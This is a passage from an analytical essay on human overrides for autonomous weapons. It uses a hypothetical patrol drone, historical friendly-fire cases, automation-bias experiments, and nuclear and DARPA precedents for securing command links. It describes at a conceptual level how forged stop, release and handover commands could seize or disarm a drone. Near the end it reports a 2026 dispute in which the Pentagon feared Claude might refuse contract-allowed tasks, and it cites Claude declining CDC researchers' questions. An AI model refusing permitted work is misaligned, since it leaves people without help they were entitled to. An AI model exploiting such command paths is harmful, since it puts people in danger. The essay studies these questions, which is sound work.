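The fact that most refusals are wrong doesn't settle whether the override is a good idea. It rescues 44 lawful attacks and lets through 9 more unlawful ones, so each unlawful attack comes with 4.9 rescued ones:

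break-even = (49 × 0.9) / (18 × 0.5) = 4.9

The override does more good than harm if carrying out an unlawful attack is less than 4.9 times as bad as failing to carry out a lawful one. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. The middle columns give the result without the override, then with it.

| Assumption | Lawful attacks blocked | Unlawful attacks carried out | Break-even |
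|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 49, then 5 | 2, then 11 | 4.9 |
| Operators release only 10% of right refusals | 49, then 5 | 2, then 4 | 24.5 |
| Operators release 90% of all refusals | 49, then 5 | 2, then 18 | 2.7 |
| The constraint blocks 1% of lawful attacks instead of 5% | 10, then 1 | 2, then 11 | 1.0 |
| Only 2 of the 1,000 attacks are unlawful | 50, then 5 | 0.2, then 1.1 | 50 |
| 200 of the 1,000 attacks are unlawful | 40, then 4 | 20, then 110 | 0.4 |

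The case for an override to fire depends most on the honesty of the people giving orders. In a disciplined force that rarely orders an unlawful attack, operators mostly use the override to correct the software's mistakes, but under a brutal commander or a leader attempting a coup, they mostly use it to carry out crimes. The designer has to decide whether to include an override before knowing who will give the orders. Better software also weakens the case for one, because it wrongly refuses to fire less often.

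Whether the override does more good than harm depends on how the actual harm compares with the break-even. If one in five lost attacks leads to a death that the attack would have prevented, and an unlawful attack kills three people, then an unlawful attack is 15 times as bad as a lost one, and the override in the original example does more harm than good. If troops are under fire and every lost attack leads to one such death, the ratio is only 3, and the override does more good than harm. Counting lives is crude, since an unlawful attack also does lasting damage to the law and to the army's reputation.

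The example treats a blocked attack as one that never happens. In practice, a commander may send a howitzer crew instead, whether or not the attack is lawful. The software's refusal would then have less effect, whether it was right or wrong. The example also keeps the orders the same in both cases, although operators who expected the software to catch their mistakes might order attacks more carelessly.

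### Designs in between

Designers can also choose something between a release for everything and no release at all. The next table applies four such designs to the original 1,000 attacks. The assumptions are again invented, and the break-even compares each design with having no release.

| Design | Assumption | Lawful attacks blocked | Unlawful attacks carried out | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
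| No release | None | 49 | 2 | |
| Operator can release any shot | As in the original example | 5 | 11 | 4.9 |
| Some constraints fixed, others waivable | The fixed ones produce 12 of the right refusals and 9 of the wrong ones | 13 | 5 | 12 |
| Delay before release | Operators release a quarter of right refusals, but a third of the lawful targets they release escape | 20 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Higher authority must also approve | A superior judges as well as the operator, and independently | 9 | 6.5 | 8.8 |
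| Release for self-defence only | People are under attack in 10 wrong refusals and 2 right ones | 40 | 3 | 9 |

Mixing fixed and waivable constraints does well here because the fixed constraints are assumed to be the more accurate ones, which is also the sensible way to sort them. A constraint is a good candidate for fixing if the weapon can check it reliably, it would block few lawful attacks, and it protects people who have no other defence. A ban on attacking a hospital with a large red cross on its roof probably qualifies. Surrender is a much harder case, because a man who has dropped his rifle has no other defence, but software that often mistook crouching soldiers for surrendering ones would block many lawful attacks.

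A delay gives operators time to calm down or look again. It mostly hinders attacks on targets that can move. A hospital can't move, so a delay does least to prevent attacks on the buildings that most need protection.

A higher authority is under less immediate pressure than the operator, but usually knows less about the scene and may simply accept the operator's account. The arrangement also fails if the unlawful order came from above, as it did in the Apache case and would in a coup. The approver should therefore come from outside the chain of command seeking to fire. Arkin and colleagues would send reports to military lawyers and international authorities, but only after the system has accepted a release. Requiring a lawyer's agreement beforehand would let the lawyer block the release, but would also slow it further.

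Limiting releases to self-defence reserves them for the cases where a wrong refusal does the most harm. The limit needs a strict definition, because an officer can claim that almost any attack will protect somebody later. The definition could require that an attack on people is under way and that the target is its source, and it should exclude threats to the drone alone. A sensor could confirm some of these conditions, for instance by detecting the mortar's flash.

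Planners could combine these designs in the hospital car park case by making the constraint around the hospital building absolute and the one around its grounds waivable. While the crew is setting up the mortar, nobody could release the shot. Once the crew fires on the town, the operator could ask an officer outside the unit to lift the constraint on the grounds for that one target. The drone would still have to keep its munition off the building. If the munition could land 30 m off target and the mortar stands 25 m from the wards, the drone would not fire even with the officer's approval.

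## How well people judge when to override

In the example of the 1,000 attacks, the value of an override to fire depended on how well operators could tell the software's wrong refusals from its right ones. To do that, operators need time to look again, information the software lacks, attention to the scene and a readiness to disagree with a machine that is usually right. The patrol drone's operator may have all of these at the hospital car park, but may have only the camera picture after six hours of watching an empty road.

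Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, define two opposite errors in deciding whether to trust an automated aid. Automation bias is relying on the aid more than its reliability justifies. Algorithm aversion is preferring one's own judgement despite evidence that the aid does better. An operator with automation bias would fail to stop a shot at a stretcher that the software had labelled a mortar, and would accept the software's refusal to fire when it was based on an outdated map. An operator with algorithm aversion would cancel good shots and release ones that the software had rightly blocked.

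Wood argues that an operator who simply defers to a machine is not really in control. A US delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons took a similar view, saying that an operator who only reflexively presses a button to approve recommended strikes "would be exercising little, if any, judgment over the use of force" (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*).

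### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American system that fires missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts it (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Hawley is a US Army psychologist who had worked on the system on and off since the late 1970s. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft.

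The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 22 March 2003. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the battery's crew saw a symbol on their radar screen indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and the rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. They fired, and their missile killed both men aboard the Tornado.

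The battery crew had full authority to hold fire but little reason to doubt the symbol. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered missiles from around the world, not just Iraq's, and the descending Tornado fitted them. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its aircrew did not know about. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery crew reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and had no wider picture of the airspace. The Army had also trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

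After this, Hawley writes, commanders left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, apparently to get a second look before any shot. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But a battery in automatic mode fires as soon as it has a target and a ready launcher. The missile flew towards the false track, and its seeker found a US Navy F/A-18. It hit the aircraft and killed the pilot.

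The standby setting worked as a stop override, and the director lifted it without realising that this amounted to an order to fire. Better judgement of radar tracks might not have helped, because the director had not decided to shoot at anything. If lifting standby had also cancelled the pending engagement, it would have done what the director intended. An Army board still recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unwarranted and said the board was using hindsight to judge what the director should have known.

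The setting also made false alarms likely. Defense Science Board (2005), a report by a panel that advises the Pentagon, counts nine engagements of ballistic missiles in the campaign and some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. If software mistook just one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms and nine correct ones, so an operator who trusted every alarm would be wrong almost a third of the time.

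The panel recommended giving operators more involvement and control. But the largely automatic system also did its main job well. It engaged all nine missiles, at least eight of them successfully, and none did any damage. More human authority alone would not have saved the Tornado, since the Patriot crew already had that authority. People also made a similar mistake without being misled by a Patriot's software. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had targeted it. According to the Defense Science Board, the F-16's side mistook the battery for an enemy one.

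### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian patrol boats when an Iranian airliner approached. The ship's Aegis defence system displayed the aircraft's height, speed and bearing. The airliner was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, the crew concluded that it was flying at a fighter's speed and descending, possibly to attack. The captain, Will Rogers, judged it a threat and ordered the crew to fire two missiles, which killed all 290 people aboard the airliner.

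The ship's screens showed the correct data, and people aboard at least one other American ship nearby read the same information correctly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame*. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, concluded that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. The crew expected an attack and apparently misread the data as showing one.

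*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) treats the Vincennes incident as a case of algorithm aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. The press accounts support a weaker claim, that Aegis displayed correct measurements and the crew misread them, which is different from distrusting them. It is also hard to call this an override, because Aegis had not blocked the crew from firing.

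Even so, the Vincennes is the closest of these cases to a wrong release. Suppose the ship's software had blocked the launch because the aircraft was climbing in a civilian corridor, and had displayed that reason. The message might have corrected the crew's mistake. But Rogers believed that a fighter was diving towards his ship and that he had very little time, so he might have taken the block for a fault and overridden it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the Navy responded with plans to modify the displays that show critical information on approaching targets and to give Aegis operators psychological tests for combat readiness.

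### Petrov's decision

Stanislav Petrov, the earlier example of a stop, was the Soviet officer who declined to report a missile attack in 1983. His job was to pass warnings up the chain of command, and he had no authority to launch anything. Jensen and Sharp, writing for the Lieber Institute, note that the law would have allowed him to pass this warning on. He later explained that a real American attack would have involved many more missiles than the few his computers showed.

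Petrov therefore had an independent reason to doubt the machine, which the crew that shot down the Tornado lacked. His case shows that a person can use such knowledge to reject a confident output, even when the stakes are enormous. But it is a single case, famous because he was right, so it does not show how often people succeed at this.

His doubt about the machine also led him to hold back, as doubt would have done in the Patriot battery. When a weapon blocks a shot, though, an operator with the same doubt would override it and fire.

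### Experiments on trusting the machine

Cases like these come to light because something went badly wrong or nearly did, but researchers can also count ordinary decisions in experiments. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants used the wing and tail shapes in pictures of aircraft to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy.

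After five practice rounds, each participant did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether they described the adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had already been extensively tested, and whether its advice was correct.

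People who knew a little about AI deferred to it most. With other factors held constant, the estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI. It peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more and fell to 16% for those with the most. Participants who had done well during practice also changed their answers less often.

These percentages measure willingness to defer, which is not always a mistake. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing, so they may have been wise to take advice. There is some evidence that knowing about AI helped people take its advice selectively. Among participants who did poorly in practice, the accuracy of changes made on AI advice rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased.

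In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the civilians. The 95% confidence intervals are 4–12% and 15–21%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was not, while the description made almost no difference to the civilians.

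Military training may explain the difference, but the cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of practice answers right compared with 52% for the civilians. The civilians took the test in 2022, before chatbots became common, and the two groups differed in nationality and sex. The difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, AI background, age and sex, but they do not claim to have shown its cause.

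Kahn and colleagues' result for algorithm aversion is harder to interpret. They report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that aversion is far more common than automation bias. But the analysis covers 516 cadet trials, about as many as one would expect if it included every easier round with AI advice, even those where the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, many of the "rejections" came from cadets whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

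Better software may make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. This fits Jensen and Sharp's worry about deference to usually accurate machines. The operator of a very accurate weapon would therefore have few mistakes to catch but be more likely to miss each one.

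### Taking over late

A supervisor may have to step in after hours of doing nothing. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, whose command included the Patriot school, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are very bad at this. An operator who no longer does the work has a weaker grasp of the situation, so he notices trouble later and needs longer to regain control. Over months, he also loses the skill to act on a problem once he understands it. Hawley expects anyone who suddenly has to take over from a self-driving car to have the same difficulty.

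The next table shows how much this could matter, assuming an attentive operator needs 10 seconds to notice a problem, understand it and act, and an idle one needs 30. Both figures are invented, but the times available to act come from cases in this and earlier sections.

| Situation | Time available | Left for an attentive operator | Left for an idle operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot crew facing the Tornado | About 60 s | 50 s | 30 s |
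| Ship's gun against a missile 2 km away | Under 7 s | None | None |
| Patrol drone waits to level out before firing | 3 s | None | None |
| Patrol drone waits twenty minutes before firing | 1,200 s | 1,190 s | 1,170 s |

By these figures, even an idle crew could have taken over in time to spare the Tornado, but the crew lacked information and a reason to wait. When a missile is 2 km from the ship, neither operator has time to take over, so people must decide beforehand what the gun may engage. Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* describes how operators of guns used against such missiles set limits on the speed and angle of approach of permitted targets. Once active, the gun will also destroy a friendly aircraft within those limits.

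Sending the patrol drone's signals through a satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, adds a delay. Each signal travels at least 72,000 km, which takes 0.24 seconds at the speed of light. The operator sees the scene about a quarter of a second late, the command takes another quarter of a second to arrive, and processing the video adds more. Half a second is short compared with an idle operator's 30-second delay, so it hardly affects the decision to override. It matters much more for aiming by hand, because a truck at 20 m/s moves about 10 m in that time. This is another reason to let the operator lift a constraint without also taking the controls.

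Hawley warns that operators who distrust the automation and check everything could be overwhelmed in an attack by many missiles at once. He would rather crews learn from difficult cases when to trust the system and when to question it. The Army has added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and now teaches operators to question the system's identifications. Yet Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

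### Soldiers under stress

The operators discussed so far were trying to do the right thing, but Arkin also argues for constraints on the grounds that some soldiers do not. The US Army survey he relies on is good evidence that some troops in Iraq committed war crimes, and it probably undercounts those crimes, since some people will not confess even anonymously.

But a survey of conduct and attitudes does not measure overrides. The soldiers in it had ordinary weapons, and did not have to read a message that the target was a hospital, tick a box and persuade a superior to send a second code before they could fire. Some of those who mistreated civilians in anger might have stopped there, and others might have found a superior who agreed with them. The survey also cannot show how often the same soldiers would have been right to override a refusal, which a designer also needs to know.

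People under stress can also make terrible decisions without intending to break the law. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading an American platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location, wounding two of his own men.

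Ramos had several sources, but they may not have been independent, because soldiers who have just heard that the enemy is near are more likely to mistake any movement for the enemy. An officer in his position would probably have overridden a weapon's refusal with great confidence, and so would a superior who heard the same reports. Ramos thinks software that pointed out contradictions in the data might have changed the outcome, though he still wants a human to make the final decision in close combat.

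### Measuring release overrides

None of these cases or experiments measures how often people are right to release a shot that a weapon has blocked. Kahn and colleagues suggest that future experiments let participants actively override a recommendation. Their existing test already comes close, because a participant who identifies an aircraft as hostile, and keeps that answer after the AI classifies it as friendly, has in effect overridden a refusal. The published results pool these trials with those in which the participant answers "friendly" and the AI classifies the aircraft as hostile. Separating the two would give a first estimate of how often people are right to override a refusal, at least for cadets looking at pictures.

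A fuller experiment would test serving operators on a simulated weapon that refuses some shots rightly and others wrongly. It would need to record how often operators override each kind of refusal. Some operators should face the refusal after a long, quiet watch, and some should need a second person's approval to override it, to show whether the approver catches the operator's mistakes or repeats them.

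The number of trials matters because right refusals are rare. If operators released 10% of 200 right refusals, the true rate would probably lie between about 6% and 14%, assuming independent decisions. At the rate in the 1,000-attack example, it would take about 11,000 real attacks to produce 200 right refusals, whereas a simulator can produce them in a few weeks. Simulators are less realistic, though, since nobody in one is in danger or has just lost a friend.

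Armed forces could also learn from their own logs, which would record every override and the reason for the original block, but not whether the operator or the machine was right. After a strike, investigators can visit the site and try to establish who was there. But when an operator accepts a block, the people on the screen usually walk away, and it may be impossible to find out afterwards whether they were carrying a mortar.

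## Security of the override path

An operator's good judgement offers no protection if someone else sends the order. The patrol drone receives only radio messages, so attackers may also be able to use any override that designers add for honest users.

### What a forged command can do

An intruder who forges a stop override disables the weapon, much as a breakdown would, except that an enemy can choose when it happens. The drone keeps flying and watching but will not fire, so the mortar crew in the car park can carry on shelling the town.

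A forged release removes the protection against the operator's next mistake. If the drone's software chose its own targets, a forged release could lead directly to a strike on the hospital.

An intruder who forges a handover gains control of the patrol drone. The drone's software checks only the zone, so the intruder could fire at people waiting for a bus outside it, or steal the drone.

| Forged command | If two people can lift the hospital zone | If the hospital zone is fixed |
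|---|---|---|
| Stop | The drone does not fire | The drone does not fire |
| Release | Nothing blocks the operator's next shot into the hospital grounds | The drone ignores the command |
| Handover | The intruder can fire anywhere outside the zone | The intruder can fire anywhere outside the zone |
| Handover and release | The intruder can fire anywhere, including at the hospital | The intruder can fire anywhere outside the zone |

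A fixed constraint limits the damage because no command, genuine or forged, can lift it. How much it helps depends on which limits the planners fixed. A fixed zone around a hospital protects only that hospital, while a fixed outer boundary would also stop a thief from flying the drone to the capital and firing there.

A constraint on where a drone may operate is fixed only if nobody can change it over the radio link. If somebody can upload a new map in flight, the upload is an override path too. The constraint also depends on the drone knowing where it is, so an enemy who feeds it a false position can in effect move the zone without sending any command.

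A fixed constraint does not protect against a forged stop command. But making the command harder to forge need not make it harder for an officer to use. The officer can press one button, and the console attaches a code that the drone checks. On a warship, the stop command for the close-range gun can run through a cable inside the hull, so an outsider has no radio message to forge.

### Protections

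Each of the usual protections deals with one kind of intrusion and leaves others open.

| Protection | What it does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | The drone accepts a command only with proof that an authorised sender issued it | A thief who has the sender's codes |
| Fresh codes | Each code works once, so a recording of a genuine command is useless | Theft of codes that nobody has used yet |
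| Separate channels for stop and release | An intruder in the stop channel can disarm the drone but cannot lift its constraints | Flaws in any receiver or software that both channels share |
| Tamper resistance | The drone erases its codes if somebody opens it | Experts with a captured drone and plenty of time |
| Logs | Investigators compare what the console sent with what the drone received, and find any command nobody sent | The first forged strike, because the comparison comes afterwards |
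| Two-person rule | An intruder needs two sets of codes | Anything that gives away both sets at once |

The physicist Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, worked out how codes could protect a similar command to destroy a nuclear missile in flight. He proposed making the code a random number rather than an encrypted phrase such as "destroy the weapon". An enemy who intercepts one random number learns nothing about the next.

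A code of 32 binary digits has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values. If the missile accepts 100 tries, an enemy's chance of guessing the code is 100 divided by 4.3 billion, or about 1 in 43 million. Even against 1,000 weapons with different codes, the chance of guessing any of the codes is only about 1 in 43,000. With odds this low, designers should probably worry much more about theft than about guessing. The limit on tries also means that a receiver may reject the right code after too many wrong ones.

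Changing the codes regularly limits how long a stolen code works, but the missile then has to send each new code to the control centre. Frankel would disguise it with a secret key that both ends already hold. The method uses exclusive OR, which was dangerous as a firing rule but is harmless here. Combining the code 011010 with the key 110110 gives 101100, which is all an eavesdropper sees. The control centre combines this with the same key to recover the code. Frankel's version swaps the ones and zeros in the message, which works equally well. The two ends must not use a key twice.

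### Two keys that fail together

Suppose a release needs two keys, and an enemy has a 0.01 chance of compromising each one in a given year. If the two compromises are independent, the chance of the enemy getting both keys that year is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

Now suppose that 10% of compromises hit both keys together. Perhaps the two consoles share a network, or the same contractor maintains both. The chance of a shared compromise is then 0.001, and each key has a 0.009 chance of a separate one:

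chance of losing both = 0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.0011

This is about 11 times the figure for independent keys, and nearly all of it comes from shared compromises. Halving the risk to each key would halve the total, to about 0.0005. Reducing the shared portion from 10% to 1% would cut it to 0.0002. A third key with the same shared weakness would hardly help, because the 0.001 risk from shared compromises would remain. Making the two keys different from each other is therefore better than adding more keys of the same kind.

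The example of the 1,000 attacks gives an idea of what these probabilities mean in lives. In the version where troops are under fire, the override to fire saved 44 people and cost 27, for a gain of 17. Suppose the force makes those attacks in a year with 100 drones, each with its own keys. Suppose also that an enemy who gets everything needed to release one drone takes its controls as well, and uses it for a single strike that kills 50 patients. The average number of deaths from forged releases would then be:

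- one key: 100 × 0.01 × 50 = 50 a year
- two keys with 10% shared compromises: about 5 a year
- two independent keys: 0.5 a year

The override saves more people than it kills if it requires two keys, even imperfectly separated ones, but not if it requires only one. Using the same codes for all 100 drones would not change the average harm, provided the codes were no easier to steal. However, the harm would come all at once, because a single theft would give access to every drone.

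A second key also makes genuine releases harder to obtain. If each officer is unreachable 5% of the time, a rule that requires both fails almost 10% of the time. Frankel suggests splitting a code into several parts so that a smaller number of them is enough. If any two of three officers can approve, the rule fails only about 0.7% of the time. But the thief could then use any of three pairs of keys, so the risk, assuming independent thefts, rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0003. The added reliability seems worth that extra risk when a release would protect troops under fire.

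### Nuclear locks and the missile that nobody can stop

Nuclear weapons are the longest-running precedent for this problem. American weapon designers call their aim "always/never": the weapon should always work when the proper authority orders it and never work otherwise. These goals conflict because any lock that prevents unauthorized use may also block an authorized order.

The best-known lock is the permissive action link, which War on the Rocks describes as a code that someone must enter correctly before the warhead arms. According to Frankel, these links reached American weapons overseas only in the 1960s, after the US arsenal had grown to 20,000 weapons. They were meant to stop anyone who possessed a weapon from using it without permission. In 1990 the thousands of nuclear weapons on US Navy vessels still had no such locks and depended on human procedures. A similar lock on the patrol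 drone's munitions would prevent a captor from firing them, though the captor could still fly the drone.

Blair's *Loose Cannons* (2020) describes how an American launch order carries authentication and unlock codes directly to the commanders of submarines, bombers and land-based missiles. The system "was designed to speedily enable, not block" a presidential order. The codes establish that the order is genuine, not that it is lawful or sane, so authentication offers no protection against a leader who orders an attack on political opponents.

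Once a nuclear missile has left its silo, no command can stop it. Safety officers can destroy a test missile that goes off course, but when Frankel wrote, the United States had never put a destruct mechanism on a nuclear-armed missile. Yet a 1971 agreement obliged the United States and the Soviet Union to make every effort to destroy or disarm a weapon launched by accident.

One objection was that an enemy who obtained the stop code could use it to disarm the country during a nuclear war. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* quotes General Thomas Power, who led the US Strategic Air Command, as saying that a recall or self-destruct mechanism would let people with inside knowledge "dud" the weapon. It also quotes the journalist Eric Schlosser, who wrote that the command refused the mechanism for fear that the Soviets would find a way to detonate all the missiles in flight.

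Frankel answers that commanders could store the codes in separate places, so that a spy would get only a few, and could split each code between two or more centres. He admits that these measures cannot reduce the risk from espionage to zero. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, had told him, "The President would want to be told that there is no risk."

Frankel adds a "disable code" to prevent an enemy from using a stolen destruct code during a war. In peacetime and in a crisis, the missiles would obey a command to self-destruct. After an irrevocable decision to go to war, the control centre could send the disable code, which would permanently switch off the self-destruct mechanism. Frankel would leave the mechanism on for missiles launched on warning of an attack, because the warning might be false.

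This answers the objection by giving up the ability to stop missiles once the war has begun. The disable code also creates a new vulnerability, since anyone who stole it could make an unauthorised launch impossible to stop. Frankel suggests keeping disable codes high in the chain of command, even if lower commanders hold the launch codes. He also mentions the fear that a president who could abort missiles in flight might "play chicken" with them, but finds nothing in the previous 40 years to suggest that one would. Drone operators might be more easily tempted than a president to fire early and reconsider afterwards.

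The objection to a stop is much weaker for the patrol drone. An enemy who stole one drone's stop code would prevent some shots, while an enemy who stole the code for a missile force could leave a country unable to deter an attack. However, an army that gave all its drones the same stop code would face the full risk that worried Power. Drones are also easier to capture than missiles, because guards surround a silo, whereas an army at war expects to lose drones over enemy territory with their codes on board.

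### Captured drones and verified software

In 2009 US officials acknowledged that militants in Iraq had been recording unencrypted video from American drones. In 2011 Iran displayed a nearly intact American reconnaissance drone and claimed to have brought it down electronically, while American officials blamed a malfunction. Neither case shows that anyone forged an order to fire. Intercepted video can warn a mortar crew that it is being watched, and a captured drone gives an enemy time to study its receiver and codes.

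Tests provide better evidence. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes how testers got into an unprotected quadcopter through its video camera, took control from its operators and flew it back to their own base, in effect forging a handover.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had set out to prevent such takeovers through its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Its engineers used formal methods, which means they wrote software so that a computer could check a mathematical proof that the code met its specification. They also partitioned the software so that an intruder in the camera's code could not reach the flight controls.

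The programme moved from the quadcopter to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that professional testers compromised the original helicopter within an hour. The testers had the design documents and source code, which a real enemy would usually lack. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, they then had six weeks to attack the rebuilt version and failed. The engineers gave them access to the camera's partition, but they could not get out of it. They failed again during a flight with two test pilots aboard.

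This is strong evidence, with some limits. In their final report, quoted by Cofer and colleagues, the testers call the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack", a weaker claim than DARPA's talk of a mathematical guarantee might suggest. They found no exploitable flaw in the rebuilt parts, but the helicopter's flight computer kept an ordinary commercial operating system, shielded by the verified software on another computer. The testers were also people working in the 2010s, and software agents like those that broke into Hugging Face could try far more attacks in six weeks.

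The proofs also covered conventional code, and nobody has a comparable proof that a classifier can tell a stretcher from a mortar. The U.S. Army's *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* mentions a later DARPA programme, SABER, which aims to use expert attackers to assess military systems that contain AI.

The most important limit for an override is the assumption that an authorised user may issue any command, including one that destroys the aircraft. Cofer and colleagues made this assumption and thought it would be a mistake to restrict commands in advance. They accept that nobody can rule out jamming, and that if an attacker takes over an authorised user's identity, "no straightforward mitigation is possible". The secure helicopter would therefore carry out commands from an attacker with the right credentials. A fixed constraint partly remedies this, because it restricts the attacker as well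 as the user, but it requires designers to give up the assumption that every authorised command is legitimate.

The helicopter limited what each ground station could do. Under a NATO standard for controlling drones, one station may have permission only to point the camera, while another may also set the route. Cofer and colleagues modelled the software that assigns these permission levels and checked that the aircraft would not obey a station without the required level. An intruder who captured a camera station could not steer the aircraft unless someone had given that station more authority than it needed.

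### The supplier as a holder of authority

The company that writes a weapon's software may also have authority over the weapon. If it can send updates or withdraw a service during operations, it can in effect stop the weapon or change its constraints, and so can anyone who breaks into the company's systems. A dispute over this kind of authority reached the American courts in 2026, although it concerned a general-purpose AI model, not fire-control software.

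American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute that followed over its terms of use. Anthropic's terms ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to accept "all lawful uses" instead, and Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it three days to agree. He said that if it didn't, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the limits. Anthropic refused, and the government applied the label.

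Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that Anthropic knew its models' failures better than a customer could. It accepted that military decisions belong to the military rather than a company, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon argued that private companies should not be able to constrain military action, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026). The Justice Department added that the restrictions left the military uncertain how it could use Claude and risked disabling military systems during operations. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank aligned with President Trump, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier that the military depends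 on and that "reserves control over lawful military uses". A commander does need to know before an attack whether the software will work.

The district court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not enforce its limits on the government's version of Claude after deployment or directly see how the Pentagon used it. The limits were purely contractual. In August the court ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism.

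In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation under a different law. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that, in the majority's view, the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. By then the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

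Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the government's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial version, and the district court found no sign that the agency suspected malice. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) considers a rehearing likely. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November.

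The kind of control a supplier has matters to a weapon designer. The weapon does not check contract terms, so it will fire even if the shot breaches the contract. A refusal trained into a model works more like an onboard constraint, though it is harder to predict than a zone on a map. A live channel for updates or shutdown is an override path, and it may reach every weapon that runs the software. The district court found it undisputed that Anthropic had no such channel to the deployed model, while the appeals court was concerned with the training and with future versions.

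A supplier's limits still have some benefits. A leader planning to turn drones on protesters would need one more party to cooperate, and engineers may know of a failure that generals do not. But nobody elected the company, and its limits may be mistaken. Commanders can plan around a limit that both sides know about and test before delivery, but they cannot plan around a shutdown in the middle of a battle.

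Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose that the state own the constraints, the logs and the final authorisation, and treat commercial models as replaceable parts. Their argument is conceptual, without experiments, but it fits the case for keeping a weapon's checks separate from the model that plans its attacks. If the army owns the small program that checks the hospital zone, a supplier's new model cannot remove the zone. Losing one model also does not ground the drone, provided another can replace it. The arrangement does not protect against a state that is itself the danger.

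### The memorandum against supplier shutdowns

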